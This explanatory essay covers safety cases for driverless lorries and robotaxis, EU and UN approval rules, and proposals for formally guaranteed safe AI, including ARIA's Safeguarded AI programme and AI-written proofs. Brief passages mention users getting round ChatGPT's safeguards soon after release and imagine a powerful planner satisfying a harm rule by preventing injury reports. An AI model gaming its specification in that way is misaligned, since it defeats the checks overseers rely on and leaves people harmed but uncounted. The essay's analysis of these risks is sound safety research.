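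Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up, even though they can't count the unknown ones. Suppose they sort 100,000 trips by the most unusual event in each, and 50 kinds of event occur exactly once. The chance that the next trip brings a kind they have never seen is then about 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised during wartime codebreaking. It assumes that future trips resemble past ones, and it doesn't predict what the new event will be.

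### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a record can support each one. Railways, aviation and the nuclear industry used safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a driverless car.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published its safety case framework in 2021. The main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five other claims support it.

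| Aurora's term | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proficient | the vehicle is safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | it is safe when something breaks |
| Continuously improving | the company evaluates and corrects safety problems it finds |
| Resilient | the vehicle is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | the company itself is trustworthy |

Under "proficient", one branch might concern red lights. This version is an illustration and not Aurora's text:

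- Claim: the lorry does not run red lights.
- Argument: a checker rejects every plan that crosses a stop line on red, so the lorry can run a light only if perception misreports it or the brakes fail.
- Evidence: a proof of the checker's code, measured rates of missed lights in each kind of weather, and brake tests.
- Assumption: the lorry also recognises temporary lights at road works.

The branch uses a proof only for the checker. The rest depends on statistics and on an assumption that somebody has to check. Setting out the argument this way makes it fairly easy to find the weakest part, which here is probably the temporary lights.

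Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, that sets out what such a case should contain. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicles are in service. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular test.

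Aurora declared its safety case for driverless runs between Dallas and Houston complete in April 2025 and began the runs shortly afterwards. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the lorries and was concerned about prototype parts in them. Aurora said its analysis showed no need for this, but PACCAR wanted more assurance than the safety case had given it.

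### What regulators accept in late 2026

The European Union has the most specific approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to cover nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (edge cases) and failure scenarios (broken components). It also prescribes some of the tests.

| Situation | What the car must do |
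|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, with no cut-in | avoid a collision |
| A visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h and the car drives at up to 60 km/h | avoid a collision |
| A visible cyclist crosses at up to 15 km/h, with the same limit for the car | avoid a collision |
| A hidden pedestrian or cyclist crosses in front of the car | cut the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

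These figures are for towns and rural roads. For a vehicle that cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the car's braking (6 metres per second squared if its passengers wear seat belts), ρ its response time of 0.1 seconds and τ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a difference of 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of 27 metres. If passengers are standing, the car may brake at only 2.4, and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. As in RSS, a formula separates the crashes a car must prevent from those it may not be able to. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

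The rule for hidden pedestrians allows some collisions, because cars can't always stop in time. A car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits a child at 30 km/h satisfies the rule, though a separate clause requires cars to anticipate people they can't see.

Manufacturers must devise their own scenarios for everything outside the list, and they shouldn't restrict themselves to values already in databases. They also set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation, which at 30 mph is one death in 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate in 2013. Demonstrating that rate by driving, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 900 million miles without a death, more than three times Waymo's total to mid-2026. Approval therefore has to rest on simulation and argument, so the regulation includes criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's simulator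 is credible.

The EU also limits the consequences of a mistake by allowing a manufacturer to register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under this scheme. In March 2026 the European Commission prepared to lift the cap, first for automated valet parking, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). These systems drive at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas. They must avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or lies in their path, which is a stricter requirement than a regulator could set for a broader task.

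Rules for the rest of the world are close. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum in Geneva adopted identical requirements under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which include Japan, Britain and the EU's members, recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, only provides a template for national rules. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, an audited safety management system and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

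The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, would have to do so to stop it. More than half took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to have the full approval scheme running in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

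The United States has no equivalent. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Inside Global Tech notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. States such as California issue permits. The Department of Transportation published the UN template for comment in January 2026. For now, though, most federal scrutiny of a robotaxi's driving begins after release, through NHTSA's investigations and recalls.

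Li and colleagues point out a gap in comparing a car with a careful human driver. A car can be better than people overall and still fail where people would succeed, as Waymo's cars did at closed motorway lanes. A good safety case would need claims about both overall performance and failures of this kind.

### Arguing towards a decision already made

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product, often by an announced date. They start from the claim that the product is safe and collect evidence to support that claim. Leveson, a system-safety specialist, has long warned that this invites confirmation bias, because people who look for evidence of safety tend to find it.

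The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the work had missed the danger because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, having flown for 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. An independent adviser was also involved but did not prevent these failures.

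A fleet's record of a hundred million safe miles could encourage the same assumption. The usual safeguard is an outside assessor, but the Nimrod case shows that an assessor who only reads the documents is not enough. The EU regulation requires the authority to make spot checks and run tests to confirm that the manufacturer has built what it describes. This is better, though an authority can check only a small part of a system with thousands of requirements, and the manufacturer knows far more about the car than the authority does.

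Simulation needs its own checks, since a developer can choose the simulator that produces the most favourable results. In June 2026 delegates considered a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. An assessor could then ask whether the simulated drivers in a merging test had ever encountered a car edging into their lane.

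Some safety engineers, such as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, want the safety case to include the arguments against it. For each claim, the writers record defeaters, specific reasons it might be false, and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A useful defeater at Waymo in August 2025 would have been "The rule about priority vehicles may override the rule about school buses." The method depends on somebody thinking of the relevant defeater, and people whose bonuses don't depend on the release date are more likely to look for defeaters.

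Developers can also commit before release to what would count as failure. Suppose a company had claimed that its cars in one city would illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once a month, and had agreed to suspend driving near schools if they exceeded that limit. Austin's school district was reporting about 1.5 violations a week in November 2025. At that rate, the cars would have exceeded the limit within the first few weeks, and the company would have had to suspend driving near schools or explain publicly why it was abandoning its criterion.

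## Proposals to extend guarantees to open-ended AI systems

A safety case for a driverless car combines a few proofs with a lot of statistics and judgement. Some researchers think this won't be enough for more capable AI systems, and want the argument to rest mostly on mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Its co-authors include Seshia and Wing, who had both described how hard it is to model a car's surroundings.

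### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three parts to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI, or a single output, meets the specification in the world model. In Wing's notation, the world model is E, the specification is P, and the verifier's evidence corresponds to the proof that connects them. This evidence can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Nobody has to understand the AI, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier's check.

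Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with calculated estimates, without proving that a bridge will stand.

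The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
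| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Driving has made uneven progress on these scales. The machine-checked proof of the RSS following distance reaches level 9 as a verifier, since level 9 requires sound bounds but not a short proof. The school-bus rule is a level 4 specification because it relies on a neural network to identify buses. Waymo's generative simulator is probably a level 1 world model. A guarantee about the whole car needs a verifier, a specification and a world model, so raising the verifier from level 9 to 10 would add very little.

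Autonomous driving is one of the paper's examples. The car must satisfy a rulebook in specified scenarios, and a backup system must satisfy a smaller set of core rules outside them. The world model covers the car's components, the weather, and other road users' behaviour, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts. Monitors check the model's assumptions while the car is on the road. These are sensible things to build, and engineers have built many of them in simple form, but the example doesn't show how to accurately model the people in the street.

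### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled" and that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence is to build machines that provably meet human requirements. Under their proposal, an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof for every action it recommends.

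Their plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. Simple sensors, memory devices and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and engineers would combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. A device would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, people needn't understand the proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that took enormous effort to find.

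The claim about social systems is much harder to defend than the one about chips. The RSS theorem about traffic doesn't require predicting what any driver will do, but it depends on assumed limits that some drivers exceed.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson replies to both papers that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40.

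Dickson considers automated cars the best available test, because lives are at risk and companies have invested heavily in them. Formal methods help check the models on board, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He thinks that if such proofs were remotely practical, companies would already have produced some for their commercial value.

His next two objections concern the amount of detail such proofs would require. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated. Even a perfect simulation would need data on its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at that resolution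 would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about biology, where the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

A car can avoid a pedestrian without a map of her brain, but whether she is about to step off the kerb depends partly on what she is thinking, which no sensor measures.

Dickson also doubts that people could check a guarantee after deployment. Even if the proof is valid, a buyer has to know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. A taxi company can inspect its cars, but a knock that shifts a radar by two degrees can make a car differ from the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection.

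### Probabilities instead of certainty

The 2024 paper lets a specification set an acceptable probability of harm, which is a more realistic goal than zero failures. Dickson describes the proposals as promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British research programme described below, correctly objected that this description misreads the paper.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

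(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5 per cent chance of a safe hour. Meeting the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour this way would require an ε of about three in a trillion. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence would take 900 million miles without a model error, the same distance the car would have to drive without a death to demonstrate the limit directly.

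The calculation is pessimistic, because most model errors hurt nobody. Developers can also use recordings from ordinary cars to find model errors. If the model assumes that no vehicle brakes harder than 10 metres per second squared, any car with good sensors can collect evidence about that assumption, even with a human driving. The probability still has to come from data, because the proof can't supply it.

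### Conservative models and narrow interfaces

A world model can also allow for a set of behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works this way, and the hard part is choosing a set that is neither too small nor too large.

Physics makes guarantees easier for cars, because tyres limit how hard anyone can brake or swerve. It helps much less with an AI that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's authors, asked how anyone could produce a set that safely covers human psychology. Another commenter dismissed the idea that any useful model of this kind is feasible, which is too broad, since RSS provides one at least for following distances.

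The proponents' case is stronger for narrow interfaces. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. The first doesn't require simulating bodies if the synthesiser simply refuses sequences on a list. A commenter on Dickson's post accused him of attacking a far more ambitious proposal than the one actually made.

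The paper proposes a list of known pathogens, which is feasible because it leaves out new ones. Similarly, a car can reliably stay inside a mapped district without being able to handle everything it meets there. A later example in the paper is a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. This would require predicting what unfamiliar molecules do in the body.

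Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen. Waymo's software evidently predicts other drivers well enough to avoid most crashes, but nobody has turned those predictions into a model that an auditor could approve.

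### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs against a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative guarantees for such uses.

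In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

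Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. By December 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

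ARIA's call for these projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the result. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons for these changes are rapid AI progress and international politics, so the changes are not an admission that Dickson was right. But the main demonstrations have moved from the physical world to software, where his objections matter least. ARIA justifies the choice by noting that a purely digital attack reaches a system as bits through a wire, so defenders can in principle describe every route in. Hazards in street traffic don't arrive through any comparable channel. Ammann still lists energy grids, transport and medical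 devices for later work.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to be extremely laborious to write. The CompCert compiler took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. AI is quickly reducing that labor, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof.

ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models had to write a program to meet each specification and prove that it did. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models would probably do better. However, the tasks start from a finished specification. Success on separate tasks also doesn't show that a model could verify a large system, because proof effort has historically grown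 fast with size.

Vibecheck, the neural-network verifier that finished second in the 2026 competition, is evidence that AI can also build verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It solved 98 per cent as many regular problems as the winner, which was built on years of research. The same laboratory's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor and entered only half of the regular problem sets.

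Vibecheck's developers have expertise that most users of Claude Code lack, and one of them has worked on verification tools for years. Vibecheck's answers also require more trust than a proof in Lean. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but when a tool reports that a property holds, they mostly rely on other tools to expose a mistake. Every problem came with the network and the property already written in a standard format, so the competition tests only the verifier, which was already the most advanced part of a guarantee.

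### Whether cheap proof reaches the missing parts

Waymo's difficulties give some idea of what a nearly free proof would have changed.

| Failure | What was missing | Would cheap proof have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about priority vehicles overrode the school-bus rule | a check that the school-bus rule always came first | probably, if someone had specified that ranking |
| A remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals | a correct description of the scene | no |
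| A car entered floodwater in San Antonio | the depth of the water | no |
| Requests for help overwhelmed the assistants during a power cut | a model of the whole fleet and its staff | only once someone had built the model |

The first row describes a real gain. When proofs cost little, a company can recheck hundreds of written rules after every software update, which would have been prohibitively expensive with human provers. It would also have a reason to write down more rules.

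Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help to write specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases in which two versions disagree. For example, it might find that two versions of a rule about waiting disagree about a broken-down school bus, and a person can easily say which version is right. This replaces the hard task of writing a perfect rule with a series of easier judgements. The method can still miss a case that both versions get wrong in the same way.

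No program can check that a specification matches what people want, so people have to trust an AI-written specification in a way they don't have to trust an AI-written proof, which a program can check. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become the main things people must audit as proof gets faster, and the programme is funding tools to help them. How much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, which she lists as an open question. A small gap in a specification is also more dangerous when the planner is powerful, because the planner may find the gap. For instance, if a rule measures harm to pedestrians by counting reported injuries, a planner could satisfy it by preventing reports.

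World models are easier to check, because they make predictions. A language model can write a simulation of a junction as a readable program, which engineers can compare with recordings and correct. This comparison has the same limits as for any other driving simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. They would keep many candidate models, each weighted by how well it fits the data, so that the system becomes less confident when their predictions differ. Computing the weights exactly is usually infeasible, but approximations are improving.

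Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling, at least until it far exceeded human experts, by which time he thought it would be too late. His forecast about modelling seems less likely to hold now that AI has advanced faster than even Dalrymple expected. His point about measurement doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A better model could predict which roads in San Antonio will flood, but a car that reaches one of them still needs a measurement of the water's depth, and the cheapest source may be a depth gauge beside the road.
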